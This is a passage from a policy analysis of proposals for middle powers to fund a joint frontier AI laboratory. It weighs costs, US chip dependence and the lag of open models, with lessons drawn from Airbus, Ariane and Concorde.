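Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The EU, Canada and Australia had a combined GDP of roughly $25 trillion in 2025, so the three founders would pay about 0.5% of it each year. If Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, the combined GDP would be about $35 trillion and the annual cost would fall to 0.36% of it. For comparison, NATO's long-standing target for defence spending was 2% of GDP.

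Five American companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, an average of more than $140 billion each. The project would spend slightly less than that average each year, so $500 billion is a plausible budget for one new competitor, at least if the companies' spending stops rising.

The number of chips also looks reasonable today but would soon look small. Three million Blackwell chips can do about as much as 7.5 million of Nvidia's older H100s. That is nearly a fifth of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's figures suggest the world will have at the end of 2026. If the world total keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the same chips would make up 7.5% of it at the end of 2027 and 3% at the end of 2028. The project would have to install most of its chips quickly and then keep buying newer ones.

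### The ECFR club and a "CERN for AI"

The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposes a looser and cheaper arrangement. Its paper *Capability club*, written before India's AI summit in February 2026, recommends that the EU start a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

Members would run joint research programmes on alternatives to today's methods, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world. They would also share computing power. The EU would open its gigafactories to other members in return for a reasonable payment and access to their computers. Finally, members would offer their AI to poorer countries, which often have to choose between American and Chinese products.

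ECFR sees these joint programmes as a possible basis for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a CERN for AI as a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models. CERN shows that governments can share an expensive machine for decades. But it publishes its results and has no commercial rivals, whereas a frontier AI laboratory would have to protect its models and compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies.

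The club would be easier to start than the Moonshot because members could join one programme at a time and leave without losing much. For the same reason, Washington could break it up more easily. The club also depends on researchers finding a cheaper way to reach the frontier, which ECFR accepts would still need a lot of computing power.

### What governments and companies are already building

The EU announced in February 2025 that it wanted to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. It will provide about half of the public money in the July 2026 tender (up to €10 billion), and national governments will provide the rest. According to ECFR, each gigafactory can hold up to 100,000 advanced chips. If companies built all seven at that size, the sites would hold 700,000 chips in total, less than a quarter of Leicht's three million, and many separate users would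 share them.

Japan's Noetra has 44 investors, including MUFG Bank. Companies including Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda are taking part in its research, alongside a national research institute. It will use about 27,500 chips from Nvidia's Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell. That is less than 1% of the number Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. However, Noetra is building models for robots and industry and is not trying to match the leading general-purpose models.

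**South Korea** makes its developers compete for government support. In August 2025 the government pledged about 530 billion won ($390 million) to five teams, with regular reviews to decide which would keep it. It dropped two in January 2026, including a team led by the internet company Naver, whose model reused a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The programme has produced models quickly and for very little money, but it is a national contest and would be hard to merge into one international laboratory.

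Mistral, the French developer, has raised $3.5 billion for data centres, according to The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026). Brookings notes that it now also sells computing capacity and hosts other companies' models, and that it relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for money and customers. Mistral still develops its own models, but its expansion into these services suggests that model development alone is hard to finance in Europe.

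Canada has done the most to bring other countries together. Carney called for an alliance of middle powers in January 2026. A month later, Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology, according to Global News' *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S*. The Canadian developer Cohere has since signed an agreement to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha. The two governments are also funding LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). Canada will provide up to C$150 million and Germany up to €100 million. LawZero is trying to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, which is closer to ECFR's bet on new methods than to Leicht's plan.

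Canada also joined the EU's shared supercomputing network at an October summit in Montreal. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply to use Jupiter, a powerful machine in Germany, and Canada might later connect its own C$890 million public supercomputer, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. At the same summit, Carney announced that Ottawa would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, paid in stages. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* lists Nvidia among the private investors.

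Cohere's chief executive says the company builds frontier AI, but its models were trained with an estimated amount of computation well below that of the leading systems. If the Moonshot's three founding countries shared the cost in proportion to GDP, Canada would owe about US$45 billion, roughly 40 times what it is offering Cohere. Canada's AI minister went to Berlin in early November for more talks on AI sovereignty, but neither Canada nor Germany has announced a joint frontier model.

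### Dependence on American chips

The project would need Washington's permission to buy Nvidia's chips. Leicht thinks Nvidia would like another large customer, but Washington would have little reason to agree. Supporters of chip sales to China argue that China will otherwise build its own chips. That argument does not apply to Europe, which in Leicht's view would go without them.

He suggests a trade in which coalition members would keep supplying the United States with chip-making equipment and the project could buy some of the chips in return. If Washington refused, members could limit those supplies or, at the extreme, threaten to sell to China. But the Netherlands got little from its control of ASML's machines, and the coalition that Leicht thinks could form soonest would not include South Korean memory or Japanese materials.

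Leicht also hopes that American officials would expect the project to fail and allow the chip exports before taking it seriously. That seems unlikely if governments had just publicly committed $500 billion to it. Brookings proposes shared chip stockpiles and support for factories in Japan and South Korea, but concedes that these would not close the gap in frontier computing power.

Washington could also retaliate outside AI, with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence with Europe, including on Ukraine. Leicht admits that AI policy has no clever answer to this. A larger coalition could bear more economic pressure, but its members would still depend on the United States for defence.

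### Keeping members in

Paying in advance makes a member less likely to leave. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a government's share of the cost is 40, it expects the project to be worth 60, and Washington offers it 30 to withdraw. If the government has not yet paid, it would gain only 20 by staying, so it takes the American offer. Once it has paid and cannot get the money back, staying is worth 60 to it, so it turns down the 30 and stays.

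But a government that foresaw the American offer would not join. Paying in advance also won't keep members in the project if they lose confidence in it. If the government came to think the project was worth only 25, it would leave even after paying.

guywj's cheaper first step, a coalition that bargains for access, could show which governments would stay together under pressure. It would also take time. Leicht expects the project's price to rise by at least $100 billion if governments take six months to approve it, and by more after that. A year of unsuccessful bargaining could therefore add $200 billion or more to the cost, although it might also persuade governments that they had no alternative.

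### Customers

Leicht expects governments to pay for most of the project, because private capital markets in middle powers are too small to fund a frontier laboratory. He also sees little commercial case for being second-best, and points out that xAI has rented computing power to Anthropic, a competing model developer. He therefore wants governments to treat the model like a warplane, which they buy because they need it, not because it will make money. He cites Airbus as a smaller bet of this kind.

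The project could still earn some revenue. Its member governments and their companies would be natural customers, and some foreign buyers might prefer a supplier that Washington could not shut off. Mistral already has customers in the United States. But Leicht thinks Europe has been worse at selling software than at building large infrastructure, so he would expect the project to lose money for some time.

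Governments can afford those losses more easily than a start-up could, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year, whereas an aircraft stays useful for decades. Members would have to keep paying for new models after the first four years unless sales had grown enough to cover the cost.

### Slow decisions

Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay would cost an ordinary American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A frontier project would also lose ground to its competitors during that year.

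The EU took over 17 months to open the tender for its gigafactories after announcing the plan. A project on Leicht's scale would be harder to approve. Every member state must agree to changes to the EU's long-term budget, and new sources of revenue also need ratification in each country. Brookings expects legal challenges to any new joint borrowing, and the EU must start repaying its pandemic debt in 2028. Willing governments could avoid the unanimity rule by paying from their national budgets, but each would then need its own parliament's approval.

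Leicht's design is meant to put all the slow decisions at the beginning. Once the money was in one account, the laboratory could buy chips and hire people without seeking approval again. This would speed up daily work, but parliaments would have to approve an enormous sum and then give up most of their control over it.

### The fast-follower variant

A coalition could instead aim to stay a few months behind the frontier and release its models as open-weight. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, suggested presenting this to Washington as a way to ensure that the world's best open model was not Chinese.

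Leicht thinks Washington would object for two reasons. If the follower stayed four months behind, criminals and hostile states could get any dangerous new capability four months after American companies developed it, leaving little time to prepare defences. The follower would also undercut those companies by giving away something close to what they sell.

The coalition could largely avoid both problems by keeping its model private and selling access only to approved customers. Chinese developers already publish models that compete with American ones, so the added commercial harm might also be small. But a private model would lose the advantage Reed had in mind, because the best open model might still be Chinese.

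Leicht also doubts that following the leaders would be much cheaper. A laboratory that did all its own research but stayed four months behind would cost almost as much as a frontier laboratory and never have the best product to sell. A cheaper follower would have to copy the leaders, for example by distillation (training a model on another model's answers). It could not do this if American companies kept their best models private.

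The argument for the Moonshot assumes that a lead of a few months would be enough to dominate other countries. If so, even a successful follower would not help. A follower makes more sense for a government that rejects this assumption but fears being cut off. If that happened, its hospitals and companies would still have a model, though one several months out of date.

### Early signs of success or failure

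A project could spend years announcing partnerships before anyone knew whether its models were competitive. The signs below would appear earlier.

| Stage | Encouraging | Discouraging |
|---|---|---|
| First six months | Members pay into an account they cannot withdraw from | Each parliament votes on its payment every year |
| First year | Washington licenses several hundred thousand chips, and suppliers set delivery dates | Washington approves small batches and can stop the next one |
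| First year | Senior researchers leave leading American companies to join | Members fill posts by nationality and spread the work among existing institutes |
| Second year | The project's engineers choose its own coding model over the available alternatives | They still depend on American coding agents |
| Second year onwards | Each new model is closer to the frontier than the last | Each new model is better than the last but further behind |

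A member's response to the offer of a separate deal from Washington would be an especially good test of the coalition. If Canada or an EU country turned down guaranteed access to American models to stay in, the coalition would be stronger than Leicht expects. If the first member to receive such an offer accepted it, others would probably ask for their own.

The gigafactory tender will be a smaller test of whether Europe can pool its resources. Brookings says member states still compete over where to put computing power and whose companies should lead. If the EU spreads the sites widely to satisfy member states and lets each site run separately, it will have more computing power but still no single place to train a frontier model.

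## What Airbus, the European space programme and Concorde show

Supporters of a joint AI project often cite Airbus as evidence that countries can catch up with the United States by working together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* lists it beside CERN as a precedent, and Suri's Hindustan Times article credits it with breaking an American monopoly.

Western European governments tried this kind of project several times in the 1960s and 1970s, with different results. Airbus became the world's largest maker of airliners. The Europa rocket never put a satellite into orbit, but its successor, Ariane, launched about half of the world's commercial satellites for many years. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, but its only buyers were the national airlines of Britain and France, the two countries that built it.

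### Airbus

In September 1967 France, Britain and West Germany agreed to start developing the A300, a wide-body aircraft for short and medium distances. France and Britain were each to do 37.5% of the work and West Germany 25%, according to Airbus' *Trouble and strife*. The French company Sud Aviation would lead the design of the airframe. In return, Britain's Rolls-Royce would supply the engines, Kingsley-Jones explains in *FlightGlobal*.

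Rolls-Royce then won a contract to supply engines for the TriStar, a larger American airliner, and gave that work priority. *Perfidious Albion?*, a history of Britain's withdrawal, describes a meeting in Derby where Roger Béteille, the A300's technical director, learned that his aircraft's two engines would cost more than the TriStar's three. Airlines would not pay more for a smaller aircraft. The partners cut the A300 from 300 seats to 250 so it could use a smaller engine. Britain, short of money and already paying for Concorde, withdrew in April 1969.

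France and West Germany signed an agreement to build the aircraft the following month and set up Airbus Industrie in December 1970. Avro Heritage Museum's *Airbus Design and Manufacturing in Manchester* recounts that the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor and made the wings. Airbus therefore kept the engineers it most needed despite losing the British government's support.

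Béteille gave each country a complete section of the aircraft to build. Airways' *Airbus Industrie Becomes GIE* lists the cockpit, flight controls and lower centre fuselage for France, most of the remaining fuselage for West Germany, the wing flaps for the Netherlands and the tailplane for Spain. Béteille visited American airlines before settling the design, since Airbus would have to win customers from Boeing. The first A300s used engines from the American company General Electric, which the French firm Snecma helped to build (Airbus' *First order, first flight*).

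Air France began flying the A300 in May 1974, but orders nearly stopped soon afterwards. At one point 16 finished aircraft stood in Toulouse without buyers. Airbus won its first big American customer by lending Eastern Air Lines four aircraft for six months. Eastern then ordered 23 in 1978. Britain decided to rejoin Airbus that August and took a 20% share the following January.

Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after its founding. Suri's summary leaves out this wait and Britain's departure.

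Governments paid for the wait mainly through "launch aid". They lent Airbus part of the cost of developing an aircraft, and Airbus repaid them with a levy on each one it sold. If a government lends $600 million and collects $2 million per aircraft, it recovers its money, before interest, after 300 sales. If Airbus sells only 100, the government loses $400 million. A bank would charge heavily for that risk. A 1992 agreement between Europe and the United States limited such loans to a third of an aircraft's development cost.

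Washington abandoned that agreement in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO ruled in 2011 that launch aid had unlawfully harmed Boeing, and in 2012 that Boeing had received unlawful subsidies too. It later allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year and the EU to impose them on about $4 billion of American goods. In 2021 the two sides suspended these tariffs for five years.

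The original WTO panel found that Airbus could not have launched its aircraft when and as it did without the loans. This is unusually good evidence that public money mattered, because the panel had to consider what would have happened without it. The United States did not impose tariffs until 2019, far too late to stop Airbus. An AI project could not count on such a delay, since Washington can refuse a chip export licence immediately.

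### From Europa to Ariane

In 1962 Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia agreed to found the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build the Europa rocket. Britain supplied the first stage, adapted from a missile it had cancelled. France built the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy the test satellites. Each government managed its own contractors, and ELDO's central staff had little power over them.

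The British stage worked well in early tests, but all four attempts to put a satellite into orbit failed. The last rocket exploded in November 1971. The expected cost had more than doubled by 1966, and Britain refused to make further commitments in 1968. The remaining members cancelled Europa in 1973.

France and West Germany had no European rocket to launch their Symphonie communications satellites, so they needed an American one. Washington would provide it only if they promised not to use the satellites commercially. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says the American government wanted to prevent competition with American satellites. France and West Germany accepted, and an American rocket launched the first Symphonie in December 1974.

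By then ministers from ten European countries had approved a new rocket, later named Ariane, at a meeting in Brussels on 31 July 1973. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* traces the programme to the American condition. Hubert Curien, a former head of both the French and European space agencies, agreed that Symphonie helped lead to Ariane, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. Both companies build European space equipment, so they have an interest in emphasising the dangers of relying on others.

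Other causes mattered. *Europeanization of Space* (Venditti, 2019) describes a Europe that had become bolder as economic crises, the Vietnam War and Watergate weakened American leadership. France had also put a satellite into orbit with its own small rocket in 1965. Europe therefore already had many of the necessary skills when Washington's condition gave it a reason to build a rocket.

The 1973 agreement gave each of the largest members a project it wanted. France got the Ariane rocket, West Germany a leading part in a laboratory for the American Space Shuttle, and Britain a satellite for communicating with ships. The European Space Agency (ESA), which replaced ELDO and a separate research organisation in 1975, took over all three. France paid more than 60% of Ariane's development cost and agreed to cover large overruns, and its space agency managed the work.

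Ariane first flew successfully in December 1979. According to a first-hand account in Via Satellite, European governments had too few satellites to keep the factories busy, so Ariane had to attract customers worldwide. Intelsat, then the leading commercial satellite operator, placed an early order. Arianespace opened in March 1980 to sell the launches.

American policy then helped Ariane by accident. The United States had planned to launch nearly all its satellites on the Space Shuttle and was winding down production of other rockets. After the Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, the government stopped using Shuttles for most commercial satellites, and American rocket makers needed years to recover.

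Ariane was less lucky in its rival, SpaceX. The American company first landed a rocket booster after an orbital launch in 2015 and reused one in 2017, which helped it offer lower prices. European governments had chosen a single-use rocket, Ariane 6, which first flew in July 2024, four years late and a year after the previous Ariane retired. Europe's smaller Vega C rocket had failed on its first commercial flight, as Dubois notes in *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis*.

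Europe then had to buy launches from SpaceX, including for its Galileo navigation satellites. In 2024 SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets more than 130 times, while Europe carried out three launches. Ariane had given Europe independent access to space for over four decades, but Europe temporarily lost that access once an American competitor began to move much faster.

### ESA's contract-return rule

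ESA tries to give each member's companies contracts in proportion to what their government pays, a rule known as "geographical return". It measures the result as

*r* = share of contracts ÷ share of payments.

If a country pays 20% of a programme's cost and its companies receive 15% of the contracts, *r* is 0.75. ESA then tries to direct more work there until *r* is close to 1.

The rule makes it easier for governments to justify their payments, because most of the money returns as jobs at home. But it can exclude the best supplier. If a French company would make a part for 10 and France has already had its share of the work, ESA may have to pay an Italian company 13 for it. The rule also makes rockets harder to redesign, because removing a part may leave a member state with less work than it paid for. SpaceX has no such obligation and makes most of its components itself.

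*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) argues that middle powers should merge their national AI efforts into one company, and warns against permanent national quotas. Quotas could be especially harmful in AI because a member might insist on having its share of the chips at home, while large training runs work best when the chips are close together.

### Concorde

Britain first looked for an American partner to build a supersonic airliner, but the Americans wanted a faster aircraft made of steel. Britain then turned to France. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) uses Cabinet papers to show how quickly the commitment grew. In July 1962 the draft agreement covered only feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By 29 November it had become a treaty to design and produce an aircraft.

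The British Cabinet expected Concorde's development to cost £150–170 million and knew that neither the manufacturers nor the state airline BOAC would risk their own money. One paper predicted sales of "substantially less than 170" aircraft, while the aviation minister spoke of at least 150.

The treaty has seven short articles (UK Government, *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft*, 1963). Britain and France promised to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally, and to give equal attention to the medium-range version France wanted and the long-range version Britain wanted. The treaty set no limit on spending and did not mention withdrawal. A British minister confirmed in Parliament that it had no break clause (Hansard, 1973).

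A new British government tried to leave the Concorde project in October 1964, but France refused to cancel it. The British government feared legal action, and *A Treaty too Far?* reports the argument that cancelling could cost more than continuing. Britain stopped trying to leave in January 1965.

In 1968 Britain and France agreed on what would count as a "fundamental change" that could justify jointly cancelling Concorde. By early 1974 a joint committee of officials had concluded that the near disappearance of the market was such a change. That July, the two governments nevertheless decided to finish the 16 production aircraft already under way.

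Concorde's costs rose about tenfold, from at most £170 million to more than £1,700 million. Inflation and the devaluation of the pound caused part of the increase, and design changes caused much of the rest. In 1966, for example, the partners dropped the medium-range version, a change that Owen thinks added years to the programme. In 1962 Britain expected its own contractors' development work to cost £75–85 million. It had spent about £155 million by January 1969, according to Hansard (1969), and British taxpayers eventually paid about £880 million.

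By 1967, 16 airlines had reserved places in the queue for 74 Concordes, although the head of the British manufacturer called these "phoney orders". Pan American gave up its places in January 1973, and the other foreign airlines followed. British Airways and Air France each received seven aircraft, in effect as gifts from their governments. New York's port authority initially banned Concorde from Kennedy airport because of its noise.

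Britain and France made hasty decisions about Concorde because they feared an American competitor, but the United States abandoned its own supersonic airliner in 1971. A coalition of middle powers that copied the leading American AI companies could likewise copy their mistakes.

### What went with success

| | Airbus | Europa | Ariane | Concorde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | One company led the design | Each government ran its own part | France led and paid most | Joint committees |
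| Division of work | A complete section for each country | Mostly one rocket stage per country | In proportion to payments | Equal halves |
| Exit | Britain left and later returned | Britain reduced its role | Members chose how much to contribute | The treaty had no exit clause |
| Foreign buyers | Many, after slow early sales | None | Many | None |
| American competitors | Already dominant, but with long product cycles | Already launching commercial satellites | Slow to recover in the 1980s, then much faster | Abandoned their own version |
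| American restrictions | None on the first engines | None that stopped the rocket | Limits on Symphonie encouraged the project | A temporary ban in New York |

The two successes, Airbus and Ariane, had clear leadership and customers outside the countries that paid for them, while Europa and Concorde had neither. All four projects divided work by country, so doing this did not by itself cause failure.

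Europa and Ariane are the most useful comparison because many of the same countries and companies worked on both. The change from separate national management to French leadership could explain why Ariane succeeded. But Ariane's engineers had also learned from Europa's failures, and France was now willing to pay more, so the comparison cannot show how much the change in leadership mattered on its own.

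Four projects are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. All four had public money, so money alone cannot explain why two of them failed, though Airbus might not have succeeded without it.

Supporters also tend to cite Airbus because it worked. Tan and colleagues mention less encouraging examples, including the European cloud project Gaia-X and the long-delayed ITER fusion reactor. A fair estimate of an AI project's chances would have to count these too.

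Strict exit rules can hold a joint project together, but they can also keep members in a project that is no longer worth pursuing. Airbus survived Britain's departure because the remaining partners could pay for the project and Hawker Siddeley stayed. Concorde's treaty kept its members in, as Leicht's ban on refunds is meant to do, but it kept them there long after the case for the aircraft had collapsed.

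Tan and colleagues recommend clear milestones and a planned shutdown if the company fails to meet them. An AI coalition could combine this with Leicht's proposal by refusing refunds to individual members but ending payments for everyone if the project missed a target. The target would have to be specific, such as coming within six months of the best American model by a certain date. Payments would have to end automatically, because Britain and France continued with Concorde even after their own officials had concluded that it was not commercially viable.

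### How far airliners resemble AI models

Tan and colleagues compare the two industries in an appendix. In both, a few companies dominate, new competitors need a lot of money, and governments see a strategic interest. The size of the investment differs, however. Tan and colleagues put the cost of developing the Boeing 747 at about $10–20 billion in today's money. Leicht's $500 billion project would cost 25 to 50 times as much.

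The biggest difference between Airbus and an AI project is speed. Airbus took five years to get the A300 from its launch agreement into service, and could then keep making it until 2007. Leicht thinks an AI project might deploy a frontier model within two years of starting, but that the model would help for only "about three months". If a generation of models lasts six months, competitors would go through four generations while the project built its first. Airbus could still sell the A300s that had sat in Toulouse without buyers, because they were still good aircraft, but a model that waited as long would be obsolete.

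Open-weight models make it easier to enter the AI market, because a developer can download a capable model and improve it. A company in 1965 could not copy a Boeing 707 that way. Tan and colleagues suggest starting with ten people, three months and about $150,000 of computing time to find out whether customers want the product. But customers can download the same models, so the new company would have to offer something better than a free alternative.

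Governments also have less control over which AI products people choose than they had over which aircraft their state-owned airlines bought. In the 1960s Britain stopped its state-owned airline BEA from buying Boeing 727s, persuaded it to order British Tridents instead, and gave it £25 million in compensation. AI products, by contrast, have hundreds of millions of users. Tan and colleagues report that French developer Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of its home market in 2025. They conclude that governments will have to focus on supplying computing power and talent, though ministries could still promise to use the company's models. Leicht thinks a coalition might have to go further and protect its home market from American models.

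Launch aid would also need changes, because an AI model might not sell for long enough to repay the loan through a levy. In Leicht's "Airbus model", governments would instead own the laboratory and could later sell some of their shares. This suits short-lived products better, because the value of the shares would depend on the laboratory's future models as well as its current one, though the shares would be worth little if the laboratory never caught up.

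Airbus could buy American engines because General Electric wanted the business and other companies also made engines. An AI coalition would have no equally good substitute for Nvidia's chips. A closer precedent is the dispute over the CFM56, an engine that later powered many Airbus A320s. In 1972 Washington refused to let General Electric share technology from a military engine with Snecma, but Presidents Nixon and Pompidou reached a compromise the next year.

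That compromise gives some support to Leicht's hope that Nvidia would lobby for chip exports to the project. But General Electric owned half of the engine venture, so the United States shared in its success. A coalition might get chips more easily if it gave an American company a stake, though that would make it less independent.

### Whether a cut-off creates lasting support

Symphonie is the closest parallel in this history to the June 2026 cut-off. In both cases Europeans found that Washington could decide how they used an American service, and many wanted an alternative. Such a shock could help persuade governments to approve a project they had thought too expensive.

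But Ariane needed support for far longer than the shock lasted. It first flew in 1979, more than six years after its approval, and could still compete because rockets had changed fairly little in the meantime and France had kept paying. If computing power continued to grow at anything like its recent rate, an AI project that took six years to produce its first model would face competitors dozens of times better equipped.

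A deal like the one in 1973 might help hold an AI coalition together. One country could lead the frontier model while others led projects in robotics, chip-making or AI for science, so that each had its own reason to keep paying. It is less clear who would take France's role. If one country paid 60% of Leicht's $500 billion over four years, it would owe $75 billion a year, which is more than 2% of France's GDP.

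## How much a country loses by staying behind the frontier

A $500 billion frontier project makes sense only if a country would lose more by staying behind. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues use "frontier premium" to mean the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives. A country can do well by adopting what others build if the premium is small, but it needs guaranteed access to the best models, or a model of its own, if the premium is large.

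### The case for adoption

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, argue for adoption. They think middle powers were never going to win the race to build frontier AI. But unlike the poorest countries, middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies that AI could transform, so they could compete, and even lead, in fitting AI into government and industry. Leicht and Ball call this a generational effort and warn against waiting for "a sovereign solution that never arrives".

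In arguing for deployment, RUSI holds that models near the frontier are good enough for the great majority of uses, including manufacturing, health care and shipping. A commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) adds that it is misleading to assume that countries are in the same contest as AI companies, which compete for market share.

Brookings bases its case for industrial AI partly on data that others cannot easily reproduce, such as records from factory floors and machines. Competing manufacturers could use federated training, in which each plant improves a shared model without its raw data leaving the site. In critical services, Brookings expects reliability and control to matter more than model quality. It puts the likely cost of industrial AI at several hundred billion dollars over several years, close to the price of Leicht's frontier project. Much of that money would go into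 energy, chips and factory equipment, which would stay useful after any particular model was out of date.

Leicht and Ball's case for adoption assumes that countries can import frontier AI, and they list guaranteed access as an unsolved problem. Their case therefore does not show that a country could manage with older models. Reed later interviewed Leicht and summarizes him as arguing that countries owning frontier AI will pull further ahead once it becomes a core economic input, while other countries remain customers.

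### Who captures the gains

Forethought hopes that access to advanced AI could be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. This depends on most of the gains going to the owners of complementary inputs, such as factories and expertise. Forethought supports this by pointing out that producers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small fraction of the gains.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI adds 100 to the world's output and 70% of the inputs that complement AI are outside the United States. If AI companies keep 20, the owners of those inputs receive the other 80, and foreigners get 70% of that, or 56. If AI companies keep 60, foreigners get 28.

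The frontier premium limits how much AI companies can keep, because customers will pay less for the best model when a good free alternative exists. If free models lagged further behind, frontier developers could charge more, so a country could lose money to the premium even with full access to the best models.

The argument fails if advanced AI lets the United States replace foreign factories and expertise with its own. Forethought itself thinks the United States could by default end up producing 99% of the world's output.

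Even if a country's companies do well, its workers and government may not. Leicht and Ball expect income to move from wages to profits and towards the countries where AI is built. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that the better AI goes for its makers, the more it could disrupt unprepared countries that don't build it.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues sort possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. The conditions and strategy in the first row below come from Carnegie. In the other rows, the conditions are an interpretation of Carnegie's scenario names, and the strategies are those the conditions would seem to favour.

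| Scenario | Progress | Premium | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold a position in the AI supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut the country off |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a place among the countries allowed to use the best models |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise government and industry around cheap AI quickly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Introduce AI steadily where domestic industry is already strong |

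In Chokepoint World, extra computing power makes models much better, and American companies learn to stop others from copying their models. Export controls help keep China behind in chips. As models gain stronger cyber and military abilities, security agencies push to restrict them, and the public loses access to the most powerful ones. Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of this in the June 2026 cut-off, when Washington also temporarily barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6.

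The two variables can affect each other, because heavy spending on compute may both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. The world could also move from one scenario to another. Winter-Levy therefore recommends looking for chokepoints now, since they would be useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the most dangerous ones. The Dutch experience with ASML is a reason to be cautious about this advice.

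### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model lagged the best closed one by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It compared the best model of each kind on each day using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

The four-month figure is the time an open model takes to reach a score that is statistically hard to distinguish from an older closed model's. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

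Estimates for a single model also vary. DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier on narrow cybersecurity tasks. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put V4 Pro about eight months behind across a wider set of tests.

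Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune models to those tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by nearly a factor of two. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that can degrade the models' performance. Epoch AI adds that leading companies sometimes keep their most capable models private, which would make the true gap larger than any comparison of released models shows.

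The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. That test is small, but it is closer than a written exam to the industrial work Brookings discusses.

A model can also become much more useful without getting closer to the frontier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but they think the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

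### How much of the lag depends on copying

Chinese developers stay this close with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese developers may keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

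Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a wide range of frontier abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy. One open model, Olmo 3, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its training. Distillation works less well on small models. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of difficult science questions and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1 itself.

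If distillation cut the compute a developer needed by a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would shrink to 2.5-fold. If American companies then kept their best models private, other developers could no longer distill them, and the disadvantage would gradually return to tenfold for new abilities. Those developers could still copy published ideas and hire researchers from the leaders. Academics, for example, came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The lag would probably lengthen, but followers would keep improving.

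A country that plans to rely on open-weight models depends indirectly on American companies continuing to sell access to their best models. The four-month lag comes from a period when they mostly sold that access. The gap could also widen if American companies use their models to speed up research. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said it may already be widening.

### What four and twelve months mean

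AISI measures a model's cyber capability by how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks the model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

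Suppose the best model can complete ten-hour tasks. If that length doubles every *d* months, a model *m* months behind can complete tasks of 10 × 2<sup>−*m*/*d*</sup> hours.

| Lag | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Four months | 5.5 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Twelve months | 1.7 hours | 3.5 hours |

At the faster rate, the best model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as a model four months behind can, and nearly six times as long as a model twelve months behind can.

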